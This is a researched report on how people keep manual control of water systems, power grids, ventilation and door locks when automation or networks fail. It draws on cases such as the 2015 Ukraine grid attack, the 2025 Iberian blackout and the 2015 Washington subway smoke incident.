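In Ephrata, Washington, the SCADA system was working and logged a low reservoir at 10:54 p.m. on 31 August 2025. A fault in a copper phone line kept the alert from reaching staff, so they didn't know that manual controls were needed. Beston (2025) reports in *Ephrata releases findings following water leak incident* that staff found a large leak in the early hours of the next morning and that residents were under a boil-water notice for a week.

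These three cases are not a fair sample, since working alarms rarely make the news. But they suggest that the July attackers made the utilities' job easier by locking staff out openly. At least one victim told the FBI and EPA that it had found altered controller programs after noticing differences between several of its sites. Advisory AA26-097A warns that such changes can leave the screens looking normal. A utility with only one site has no other sites to compare it with.

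The reported failures were in conventional controllers, servers and communication links, and none was attributed to an AI system. A selector that bypasses a controller would also bypass an AI that sends targets to that controller, so the evidence on selectors probably applies to supervisory AI too. Staff might not detect an AI's error as quickly, however. If an AI set the tower's target somewhat too low, every site would still appear on the screen and every password would still work. Staff would then be in a position closer to Maple Plain's on 11 July than on 27 July, and they might not use the manual controls until the pressure dropped.

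## Can a power grid be run by hand?

People can do much of the work of running a power grid, including restarting it after a blackout, but some of the work is too fast for them. In the example town, staff have up to 12 hours to restart a water pump because the tower stores water. A grid stores very little by comparison, so generators have to produce what customers use from one second to the next.

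### Grid tasks by speed

| Task | Time available | Can a person do it? | Fallback if the usual control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | No | A second relay |
| Keeping the frequency steady | Seconds | Only the later corrections | Governors at power stations, relays that cut off customers |
| Controlling voltage and the flow on lines | Usually minutes, sometimes seconds | Usually | Regulators at generators, then switching by hand |
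| Scheduling generators and repairs | Hours to days | Yes | Telephone and paper |

A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit. If the relay fails, another one beside it or at the next substation has to act instead, because a person couldn't react quickly enough.

Frequency control is nearly as fast. European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles a second), and when a power station fails, the other generators slow down. At first the frequency falls at a rate of

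d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀Δ*P* / 2*HS*

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power and *S* is the total rating of the generators still running. *H* is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. Suppose a grid loses 1.5 gigawatts, and the generators still running are rated at 30 gigawatts with an *H* of 4 seconds. The frequency falls by 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.31 hertz a second. At that rate, it would take 3.2 seconds to reach 49 hertz, where European grids start cutting off customers automatically, which is too little time for a dispatcher to phone a power station.

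A governor measures the speed of its own turbine and lets in more steam, gas or water as the speed falls, which raises the output. It does this without a phone call. With a common setting called 5% droop, a 1% fall in frequency raises output by 20% of the machine's rating. If all 30 gigawatts of generators had room to raise their output, a frequency drop of only 0.125 hertz would be enough for them to replace the missing 1.5 gigawatts. Operators could then take several minutes to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz. The fast tasks therefore need simple local automation as their fallback, so that people have time to do the rest.

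Scheduling is slow enough to do entirely by hand. For example, AI agents now do outage checks overnight for California's grid operator. Five analysts could do the same checks in an eight-hour day, if the operator still employed them.

### Switching, load shedding and dispatch by phone

A substation connects lines and transformers through circuit breakers, which can interrupt a heavy current, and disconnectors, which can't. To take a line out of service by hand, a technician gets instructions from the control room one step at a time and repeats each one back. The technician turns the breaker's selector to "local", opens the breaker and checks its mechanical indicator. The disconnectors on either side are safe to open only after that, because opening one under load can cause a deadly arc. Returning the line to service takes the same steps in reverse.

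Breakers can work without mains power for a while. A wound spring moves a typical breaker, and the substation's battery powers the coil that releases the spring. On many breakers, a technician can also wind the spring by hand. In some newer substations, though, the "local" button is on a screen and depends on a local network.

Operators sometimes have to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep supplying the others. Relays do this automatically when the frequency drops too far. Operators can do it by hand when they see a shortage coming, for example if a power station breaks down on a cold afternoon.

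Suppose a region is 100 megawatts short, and each feeder (a line that supplies one neighbourhood) carries 5 megawatts. Operators have to keep 20 feeders off, and they switch to a different 20 every two hours to share the burden. One person in a control room can make each change with 40 commands. If remote control is lost and each substation has five feeders, crews must visit eight substations every two hours, four to switch customers off and four to switch them back on. At 30 minutes a visit, this takes two crews with no time to spare. The example town's sewage stations can go only two hours without pumping, so a two-hour cut leaves no margin, and the town would need shorter cuts or its own generators.

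Dispatch by phone is also limited by the number of sites. A central computer normally adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds. If it fails, dispatchers can phone each station with a new output level. At two minutes a call, one dispatcher can instruct 30 stations an hour. A grid with 30 large power stations could run this way for days, at extra cost, while governors corrected the frequency between calls. Calling 1,000 wind and solar farms every hour would take 34 dispatchers, and many of the farms have nobody on site to answer.

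### Losing the control centre

If a fire or an attack disables a control centre, the relays and governors keep working and most customers probably keep their power. But nobody can see the whole grid, so a line may overload without anyone noticing.

EOP-008, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, requires the organisations that control the main grid to plan for losing their main control centre. They must be able to get their backup arrangements fully working within two hours, and the backup can't depend on the main centre for anything it needs to function. Each year they must test the plan, measure how long the changeover takes and run from the backup for at least two continuous hours.

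This is a good test of readiness for a fire or a flood, but a weaker one for a cyberattack, which may disable both centres at once. Attackers can also use a working control centre against the grid, as they did in Ukraine.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, says the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers then tried to slow repairs by erasing some of the companies' computers, disabling devices that carried commands to substations, and scheduling the servers' backup power supplies to switch off.

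After a cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, staff had to restore electricity without their usual remote control. One company lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016). The attackers also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers couldn't report outages. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says crews went to the substations, switched from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers, and that all customers had power again in three to six hours. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reported that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls.

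This is the best evidence that people can restore part of a grid by hand, but the job was easier than running a whole grid. The national grid was still working, so crews only had to reconnect local networks to it. Lee and colleagues rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage reached a very small share of consumers and lasted only hours.

Manual work continued after the power came back. ICS-CERT reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints two months later. Keeping two people at each of 30 substations on three shifts would take 180 people a day, so a utility might manage it for an evening but not for a whole winter. SANS warned at the time that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

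The accounts agree on the main events, but much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. ICS-CERT relied on interviews with staff and couldn't independently review the technical evidence.

### Poland, December 2025

Ten years later, an attack in Poland damaged remote-control equipment but caused no blackout. On 29 December 2025, it hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber incident teams. The attackers disabled controllers at the typically unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. Distribution companies could no longer monitor or command the farms, but the farms kept generating power, and the national grid operator saw no effect on the grid's stability.

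The local equipment kept working, so nobody had to run the farms by hand. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation, though even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid that day. The case supports local automation, but it is a mild test of what happens when a grid loses many unstaffed sites.

The attackers also disabled protection relays in two cases. A farm that keeps generating without its relay may have nothing to disconnect it during a short circuit, unless another relay covers the same equipment. A technician stationed at the breaker can't do the relay's job, so the farm has to stop until someone repairs or replaces the relay.

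Repairing such sites takes more than turning a switch, because the attackers loaded corrupted software into controllers, deleted files, and changed passwords and network addresses. Many of the devices still had their default passwords, so the same method worked at site after site.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded stored copies of the programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

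The recovery was quick, but it depended on backups more than on manual operation. It was also riskier than the staff realised. They thought a maintenance contractor had made a mistake, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered again.

The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with both. CERT Polska advises operators to trust such a network no more than the internet if they can't control or check its security.

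### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 after the voltage rose until generators disconnected automatically. The blackout, which was not caused by an attack, shows that equipment people switch by hand can be too slow for a problem that develops in seconds.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise it by producing more than they absorb. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, uses shunt reactors (large coils) to absorb the surplus.

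The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, confirms that Spanish operators connected and disconnected these reactors by hand. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, also lists switching lines and changing transformer taps (which alter a transformer's voltage ratio) as manual. Tap changers had built-in delays (Bialek, *Iberian blackout*, 2026), so they were slow even where they worked automatically.

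| Voltage control | How it worked in Spain | Could it help in the final seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Operators switched them | No |
| Connecting or disconnecting lines | Operators switched them | No |
| Transformer taps | Operators changed them, or automatic controls did so after a delay | No |
| Conventional generators | Automatic | Yes, but few were running and some responded too little |
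| Wind and solar farms | Fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power | Not with that setting |
| Electronic compensators and direct-current links | Automatic | Yes, but Spain had few |

At 12:32, about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected. ENTSO-E says operators couldn't connect the rest in time because manual switching takes processing time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic control by generators, electronic compensators and direct-current links could have limited the voltage in that time.

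The sequence of events supports that conclusion:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise, and large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts over 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
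| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to other countries disconnected |

Each loss of generation raised the voltage further. The renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as they produced less. At a power factor of 0.98, the 500-megawatt fall in output removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The disconnection of the Granada transformer removed another 165 megavars, which raised the voltage at other plants until they disconnected too.

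The grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the Granada trip. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026), a later simulation study, assumes that switching a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds. On that assumption, an operator who reacted instantly to the first trip would have finished switching eight seconds after synchronism was lost.

Operators had little reason for alarm at 12:32, when voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts. An operator who reacted when voltages began to rise would have had almost a minute before the Granada transformer disconnected. At that point, the transformer's transmission side was at only 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. Many plants' relays measure voltage elsewhere, often on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, so control rooms may not see the voltage that triggers a disconnection.

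Operators had more time to act earlier in the day. Between 12:03 and 12:22 they saw two oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across a grid. They reduced exports to France and reconnected about ten lines to strengthen the grid. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) puts the number at 11 and reports that reconnecting them damped the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage. Operators had also disconnected reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations, so some of the equipment they needed at 12:32 was off.

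EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. Within one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two direct-current voltage settings. Control-room programs that check for the next danger typically run every five to 15 minutes, so operators can make several changes before they see the effect of the first. Manual switching helped steady the voltage until 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, but by then the grid had too little automatic control left to cope with a fast rise.

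The companies involved disagree about whose equipment failed. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its reactors worked correctly and were never meant to replace the continuous control that power stations were required to provide. EPRI, which did its review for the power station owners Iberdrola and Endesa, emphasises the grid operator's switching and shortage of automatic equipment. The European panel is more reliable on this point. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, although Red Eléctrica also had a member on it. The panel found fault with both the manually switched reactors and the generators' response.

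The panel recommends making the reactors automatic, as other countries already do. EPRI reports that France has automated about half of its equivalent devices. After a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Simple local controllers switch these devices, so they could keep working if the control room or an AI supervising them failed.

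Local automation also needs the right settings. Many Spanish plants had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the grid's needs, and some disconnected too early. The automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a power shortage. Cutting off customers removed more of the equipment that absorbed reactive power, and Bialek says this pushed the voltage up further.

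### Restarting a dead grid

People have more time once a grid has collapsed, because nothing is left to keep stable. Most large power stations can't start on their own, however, since their pumps, fans and controls need electricity first. A black start begins with the few generators that need no outside supply:

1. *Clear the network.* Operators open breakers across the dead area so that the first generator doesn't have to supply a whole city at once.
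2. *Start the first generator.* At a hydroelectric plant, a battery can power the controls and magnetise the generator while staff let water into the turbine. A gas turbine may need a diesel engine to turn it.
3. *Energise a line to a larger power station.* An unloaded 400-kilovolt line produces roughly 0.6 megavars per kilometre, so 100 kilometres of it may produce more than a small generator can absorb. Operators choose a short route or a lower voltage, or connect a reactor.
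4. *Add customers in small blocks.* If a 100-megawatt generator with 5% droop picks up 10 megawatts, its frequency settles 0.25 hertz lower, and staff correct it before adding more. The blocks have to be small because fridges and heaters all start together, and a neighbourhood may briefly use twice its normal power.
5. *Start the larger station.* It can then supply more customers and help to start others.
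6. *Join the islands.* Each restarted area runs as a separate island. Before closing the breaker between two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency and wait until their cycles line up. Joining them at the wrong moment can damage generators.
7. *Return to normal operation.* Operators reconnect the remaining customers and bring back central control and the electricity market.

Operators can direct most steps of a black start by phone, but they depend on local automatic governors and voltage regulators to keep each island steady between steps.

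In North America, EOP-005 requires a test of each black-start unit at least once every three calendar years. The unit must start without help from the grid and either energise a dead section of the substation or show that it could. Grid operators must also check their restoration plan at least every five years, using a real event, simulations or tests. Control-room operators train in restoration every year, but field staff with special switching duties need only two hours of it every two calendar years. These tests check the first generator much better than steps 4 to 6, though larger exercises such as GridEx and Liberty Eclipse cover some of the coordination.

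Britain instead sets targets for how quickly power must be restored. By 31 December 2026, its system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand across the country within five days. The operator can't black out the country to test this, so the evidence has to come from tests of individual parts and from computer models.

The Iberian restart was a much fuller test. Gouverneur reports that Spain began with power from France and Morocco and its own black-start plants. Portugal, he reports, started with two black-start plants and later got help from Spain. Portugal restored its grid in just under 12 hours and Spain in about 15 and a half. Those times would easily meet Britain's target, but Britain has only direct-current cables to its neighbours, and some of those need a live grid at both ends.

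Spain would probably have taken much longer to restore power without help from neighbouring countries. Several attempts to restart areas from their own generators failed, including in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalucía, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. Some black-start units were hard to start, and solar power that nobody could control destabilised the islands, the areas running separately from the main grid. Phones also failed at distribution companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The panel now recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and phone links that work for at least 24 hours without mains power or public networks.

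### How inverters and unstaffed substations change the answer

Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. An inverter can change its reactive power in a fraction of a second. This speed makes it very good for automatic control, but it can also make a disturbance spread faster than people can respond.

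Albustami and colleagues tested automatic responses to high voltage in simulations of four grids. In one case, a relay was set to disconnect a plant after 0.16 seconds of high voltage. Without an automatic response, the plant disconnected and nine others followed. When plants automatically absorbed another 48 megavars of reactive power, the voltage fell 28 milliseconds before the relay would have acted, and none disconnected. Over 108 simulated events, the automatic responses prevented every disconnection within two seconds, compared with 1,363 without them. The simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage fell below their trigger level. If relays reset at a lower level, preventing disconnections can require considerably more reserve.

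In such a grid, people have to do most of their work beforehand, deciding how much reserve to keep, how each inverter should respond and how long each relay should wait. Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, Bialek says. That should help more than faster operators would.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. A shortage of heavy spinning generators therefore doesn't fully explain the blackout. Inverters still make manual operation harder. Rooftop systems are too numerous to phone, control rooms can't see most of them, and their disconnections added to the trouble in Spain. Most inverters also need an existing voltage to follow, so they can't restart a dead grid unless their makers have designed them to create one.

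Operators' experience may also be less useful on newer grids. EPRI notes that they learned to anticipate trouble on grids with mostly spinning generators, and that ordinary training simulators can't reproduce how the newer grids behave. More practice on those simulators would not fully solve the problem.

Manual operation of unstaffed substations is slower mainly because crews have to travel to them. If five crews visited Poland's 30 farms and each visit took 90 minutes including the drive, the first round would take nine hours. That is acceptable if the farms keep running safely in the meantime, but far too slow if each one needs a person to keep it stable. A company that removes the staff therefore needs dependable local controls and switches that a visiting crew can use without the network.

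The same limit applies to AI, although none of these three cases involved an AI failure. People can take over from an AI that schedules repairs or suggests which lines to switch if enough of them still know how to do the work. If an AI adjusted thousands of inverters within milliseconds, its fallback would have to be a simple fixed rule inside each inverter.

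## How do people keep control of ventilation and doors?

Fans and locks often have to act before anyone can reach them. When a fire starts, the automatic response begins within seconds, and firefighters arrive minutes later. They need to be able to take over the fans, and the people inside need doors that open at once. But a fan running in the wrong direction spreads smoke, and a lock that opens when the power fails may let out someone it was meant to hold.

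### Smoke in a tall building

Hot smoke can rise through a building's stairs and lift shafts. Fans can hold it back because air flows from higher pressure to lower. They commonly draw air out of the floor on fire and blow air into the stairs and the floors above and below, so air leaks towards the fire through every gap and little smoke gets out. Dampers, which are flaps inside the ducts, open or close to steer the air. The City of Bellevue (2018), in Washington state, also accepts passive designs, which rely on walls and doors instead of fans.

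Too much pressure makes doors hard to open. The force on a door is the pressure difference times the door's area, so 50 pascals across a 2-square-metre door produces 100 newtons. Because that force acts at the middle of the door and the handle is at the edge, a person opening the door against the air needs about half of it, 50 newtons, plus whatever the door closer adds. Fifty newtons is like lifting 5 kilograms. At 200 pascals it is like lifting 20 kilograms, and a child or a frail adult may be unable to get into the stairs. A firefighter who turned on every supply fan as a precaution could therefore trap people.

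### The firefighters' panel

Many large American buildings have a panel from which firefighters can operate all the smoke-control fans and dampers. The *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* text in force in September 2024, from the state's Board of Building Regulations and Standards, describes one in detail. The Boston Fire Department's *Fire-fighter's Smoke Control Panel Requirements* (2021) identifies the code as the ninth edition, based on the 2015 International Building Code. The panel belongs in the fire command centre in a high-rise and beside the fire alarm panel in most other buildings.

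On the firefighters' panel, a fan's switch has the positions "on", "auto" and "off", and a damper's has "open", "auto" and "close". In "auto", alarms and other control points in the building can command the equipment. Once a firefighter turns the switch to another position, no other control may override it. According to a manufacturer's manual on ManualsLib, that includes the hand-off-auto switch beside the fan. The automatic response to a smoke alarm ranks below the panel, and the everyday ventilation program ranks below that. An AI that adjusts ventilation to save energy should therefore have the lowest priority.

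Massachusetts also requires the panel to be able to override devices that protect the building's equipment, except power disconnects that the electrical code requires. One of these devices stops a fan when cold air might freeze a heating coil, and another stops it when there is smoke in the duct. Either could shut down an exhaust fan when firefighters need it. The manual excerpted as ManualsLib's *Firefighter Smoke Control Station* gives equipment more protection by exempting controls that guard against electrical overload, injury or major damage. A designer has to decide before a fire which protections the panel can override, as with the protections that stay on when a water pump is in "hand".

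The panel's lights are white for normal, green for on or open, red for off or closed, and amber for a fault. On one system described at ManualsOnline, amber means a fan or damper isn't in its commanded position. A green light that only repeats the command would stay on after the fan failed. ACHR News' *How reliable is your smoke control system* therefore recommends sensing the air pressure or the motor's current, downstream of every switch that can cut the power. Pressure is the better choice for a belt-driven fan, because the motor can keep drawing current after the belt snaps.

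Firefighters also need the panel because the automatic response may have picked the wrong floor. One manual on ManualsOnline describes a system that responds to the first alarm from any floor and ignores later ones. If a fire on floor 8 sets off the alarm there first, smoke leaking to floor 9 won't make the system treat floor 9 as the fire floor, which would pull more smoke up. But if the detector on floor 9 goes off first, the system will pull smoke up to that floor until a person corrects it.

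The panel is an override in the sense used earlier, and it may not work if the automation fails. In Simplex's *Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, the switches and lights communicate with the fire alarm panel over a data link. The system monitors the link and should report a break, but the switches can't control the fans through an alarm panel that has failed. For complex systems, Massachusetts even accepts a computer interface with commands in plain English. For a true fallback, a building also needs switches at the fan starters and somebody who knows which ones to turn.

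### Fans in a tunnel

In a road tunnel with one-way traffic, fans usually blow smoke in the direction the cars are going, because vehicles ahead of the fire can drive out while those behind it are stuck and need clean air. If an operator runs the fans the wrong way, people in the queue behind the fire can't outwalk the smoke. Air moving at 3 metres a second, a typical speed for holding back the smoke of a large fire, carries smoke 180 metres in a minute, while a person walking at 1 metre a second covers 60. If traffic has also stopped ahead of the fire, neither direction is safe for everyone, and it may be better to slow the air and draw smoke out through ceiling ducts, if the tunnel has them.

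In a fatal accident in the Washington subway on 12 January 2015, a train with about 380 passengers stopped in heavy smoke near L'Enfant Plaza station, according to *Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke* (2016), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The tunnel had large fans that staff could set either to blow fresh air in or to pull smoke out. Controllers 11 miles away started two sets of fans, one at each end of the train, and both pulled. SBS's *NTSB* reports that one set should have pushed while the other pulled, and that the smoke settled over the train and stayed there.

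WTOP's *NTSB* (2015) reports that the nearest way out for the smoke was a vent shaft on the side away from the station. The station's exhaust fans instead drew the smoke past the train. One passenger died from inhaling smoke, and dozens went to hospital.

The fans responded to commands, but the NTSB found that nobody had trained the controllers in how to set station and tunnel fans during a fire. The train's own ventilation also drew smoke into most of the carriages. The driver had no written procedure for turning it off and had to ask the control centre for permission, and the steps the centre gave didn't stop all of it at once. A printed chart showing the right fan settings for each fire location and train position would have been cheap. After the accident, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on ventilation procedures, and its acting chairman said in ISHN's *NTSB urges immediate action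 on emergency response to smoke in tunnels* that some other transit systems also had inadequate procedures.

### Hospital isolation rooms

A hospital keeps a patient with an airborne infection in a room at slightly lower pressure than the corridor. If fans extract 480 cubic metres of air an hour and supply 400, the other 80 leak in around the door, and little contaminated air leaks out. A patient with a weak immune system needs a room at higher pressure than the corridor, to keep germs out. If a technician turned off the extract fans on a whole ward and left the supply running, infected air would flow into the corridor.

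The flow also determines how long the air stays contaminated. If nothing adds new germs and the air mixes well, the concentration falls as

*C* = *C*₀e^(−*Nt*)

where *N* is the number of times an hour that the fans replace the room's air. A room of 40 cubic metres with an extract flow of 480 an hour has an *N* of 12, and loses 99% of the contamination in 23 minutes. At two air changes an hour it takes 2.3 hours. Nurses can check the direction of flow without a computer by holding a strip of tissue at the gap under the door. If the air is going the wrong way, they can keep the door shut and bring in a portable filter until somebody repairs the fans.

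In August 2026, ransomware cut off central monitoring of ventilation at Winnipeg's Health Sciences Centre. A week after the attack was discovered, *Manitoba's largest hospital still working to recover from ransomware attack* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the heating, ventilation and cooling systems were still running and that staff were monitoring them locally. Shared Health, the authority that runs the hospital, said patient care was unaffected. So the local controllers kept the equipment running, as they did at Poland's wind farms, and staff took over the monitoring. If a hospital had 40 isolation rooms and each check took three minutes, one person would need two hours to check them all.

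### Locks that release and locks that hold

Designers have to choose what a lock does when it loses power. A fail-safe lock releases and a fail-secure lock stays locked, according to *Overview of common emergencies and outages*, a guide from Kisi, which makes access systems. With either type, whether people inside can get out depends on the handle.

| Lock | When power fails | Getting out | Getting in |
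|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnet | Releases | Push the door | Anyone can |
| Fail-secure latch with an inside handle | Holds | Turn the handle | Mechanical key |
| Fail-safe latch with an inside handle | Releases | Turn the handle | Anyone can |
| Cell door with no inside handle | Usually holds | Staff must open it | Staff key or release |

The arrangement in the second row suits most offices. The inside handle pulls back the latch through a metal linkage, so it works even if the card reader or server fails or an attacker takes control of them. An electromagnetic lock has no latch, so anyone leaving depends on a sensor or button to cut the current. The button should interrupt the lock's power circuit directly instead of sending a request to a controller.

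A fire alarm can release electric locks through a relay in the wire that powers them. Engineers normally design the circuit so that a broken wire also releases the door. The relay should be independent of the access-control server. A stair door must unlock but stay closed to keep smoke out of the stairs. A burglar can exploit this arrangement by setting off the alarm and walking in.

Backup batteries complicate the choice because they delay the door's release. A magnet that draws half an ampere from a battery rated at 7 ampere-hours will hold for about 14 hours. If the power fails at noon, the door will unlock at about two in the morning, when the guard may have gone home. A test that restores power after five minutes would not reveal this delayed release.

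Trains and lifts also have manual releases, and using them can be dangerous. On many trains, a handle inside the carriage disengages the door mechanism so that passengers can slide the doors apart. In a tunnel, they may step out beside a live rail or into smoke. When a lift is stuck between floors, forcing the doors may expose the open shaft, so a technician usually first eases off the brake by hand to move the car to a landing. The car may go up, because the counterweight typically weighs as much as the empty car plus about half its rated load. For example, a 1,000-kilogram car rated for 800 kilograms has a 1,400-kilogram counterweight, so with one 80-kilogram passenger inside, the car is 320 kilograms lighter than the counterweight.

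### Keeping people in

Prisoners can't open their cells from the inside, so they depend on staff to let them out in a fire. Suppose a wing has 48 cells and an officer needs 15 seconds to unlock each one. One officer would take 12 minutes to unlock them all, and four would take three minutes, but smoke can disable a person within a few minutes. A mechanical lever that releases a whole row of cells is much quicker and works without power. Staff can then move the prisoners to the next secure area, behind a fire-resistant wall, instead of out into the street.

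Fires in cells are common enough for this to matter. Cook County Jail in Chicago had more than a dozen fires in 2025, and one in an occupied cell sent two people to hospital, according to Illinois Answers Project's *Escapes. Fires. Rebellions. Trove of records reveals chaos inside Illinois county jails* (2026). The true number may be higher, because the reporters relied on records that jails are supposed to send to the state and found that jails did so haphazardly.

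Locks that fail to hold are dangerous too. In Rutherford County, Tennessee, a sweep in November 2026 found 21 or 22 faulty jail locks, including one that an officer said could be pulled out with fingertips. NewsChannel 5's *Rutherford County sheriff seeks emergency funding to fix faulty jail locks* (2026) reports that the last such sweep was in 2017, the year of an escape that the deputy chief blamed on doors not locking properly. The station also links a faulty lock to the killing of an officer at the state prison in Morgan County in February. The corrections department's statement, as reported in Broderick's *TDOC investigating homicide of a correctional officer in Morgan County* (2026), doesn't mention a lock.

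Prisoners can also escape through ventilation systems. Two men got out of a jail in Georgia through an improperly locked maintenance door in the ceiling and then the heating and ventilation system, the sheriff said in the Associated Press' *2 inmates escape from a South Georgia jail* (2026).

A manual release that works quickly in an emergency can also be misused quickly. Prosecutors in Michigan have charged a former prison officer over an assault in March 2026. Police allege that the officer deliberately opened a cell and the prisoner attacked a colleague (CBS News, *Ex-Michigan correction officer accused of opening cell door*, 2026). A prison can require two people for a group release, but the second person must then be nearby if there is a fire.

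Other secure sites have milder versions of the conflict. A dementia ward may have a lock that releases 15 seconds after somebody pushes the door, which gives a nurse time to come, or immediately if the fire alarm sounds. At a data centre, people can leave freely, and the problem is nearly always entry. A lock that keeps intruders out during a power cut may also keep out the engineer who has come to restore the service.

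### What happened to the doors when networks failed

The best-known case is the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021, though much of what people remember about its doors comes from the press. In its own account, Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages its backbone, the network linking its data centres. A command sent during routine maintenance disconnected all the data centres, and engineers had to go to the sites. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* quotes the company's statement that the facilities were "hard to get into" and that the equipment was hard to modify even for someone standing beside it.

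That account attributes the delay to security measures and doesn't mention broken badges. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) and Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* both report that employees were locked out of their offices, and Snopes says their badges had stopped working. Slow entry to the data centres is confirmed, and failed office badges are widely reported and plausible. A story that engineers cut their way in with an angle grinder is probably false. MSPoweruser's *Facebook explains the reason for yesterday's 6 hr outage* (2021) reports that Facebook denied it.

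Card readers can keep working without the network. Michigan Tech's *Card Services Offline Swipe Access* explains that most of the university's doors regularly download a list of cardholders and check cards against it when offline. Others store only the last few cards used, so a person who rarely uses that door will have to find another way in. Relying on a stored list also weakens security, because a card that staff cancel during the outage will keep working.

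This probably explains why some cloud failures have had little effect on doors. During the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, the access-control company Brivo (2025) reported delays in its service but no door failures. Salto's *The incident that set a transformation in motion* (2025) describes disruption to apps and portals that year but doesn't mention doors. Both companies have a reason to play down failures. But ProdataKey (2025) admitted that in June cards and Bluetooth passes failed at some customers' readers and some doors didn't unlock on schedule. Rebooting the controllers on site helped.

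A bad update can get past this protection. At UC Santa Barbara in November 2024, staff loaded new code to three door panels too early. When they began removing it, other panels detected a change and loaded the new code themselves, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Service Disruption* (2024). The local copies that keep doors working offline had helped to spread a common-cause failure, and staff had to restore the old code by hand, building by building.

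Mechanical keys are the simplest backup for all of these faults. Missouri S&T's *Card access outage and procedure update* says that department heads and the university police hold special keys for opening electronic doors during an outage. When a server failure affected card readers at Fairbanks in August 2026, University of Alaska's *Lenel Access Control (Card Swipe) Partial Outage* told staff there was "no widespread workaround", although some building coordinators might know another way in. The repair took about three hours. Being locked out is much worse at home in winter. Hudson Valley Post's *High-Tech Malfunction In New York That Could Become Deadly* describes an apartment complex with electronic fobs and no keys, where one resident waited nearly an hour at about −15°C for somebody to respond.

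After the 2026 ransomware attack on Winnipeg's Health Sciences Centre, Shared Health confirmed that it had affected "HVAC and door access controls", in a statement quoted by Nozomi Networks' *When Ransomware Turns Off the HVAC*. The hospital also couldn't issue or update ID cards, and it didn't say whether any door had stuck or come unlocked. The head of the nurses' union said in Global News' *Nurses union questions safety as ransomware hits Health Sciences Centre systems* that she had heard guards were going to the entrances but didn't know which doors the attack had affected. Posting guards works if there are enough of them, but a hospital with 20 entrances would need 60 a day, with one guard per entrance on each of three shifts. It would probably lock most entrances from outside and still let people exit.

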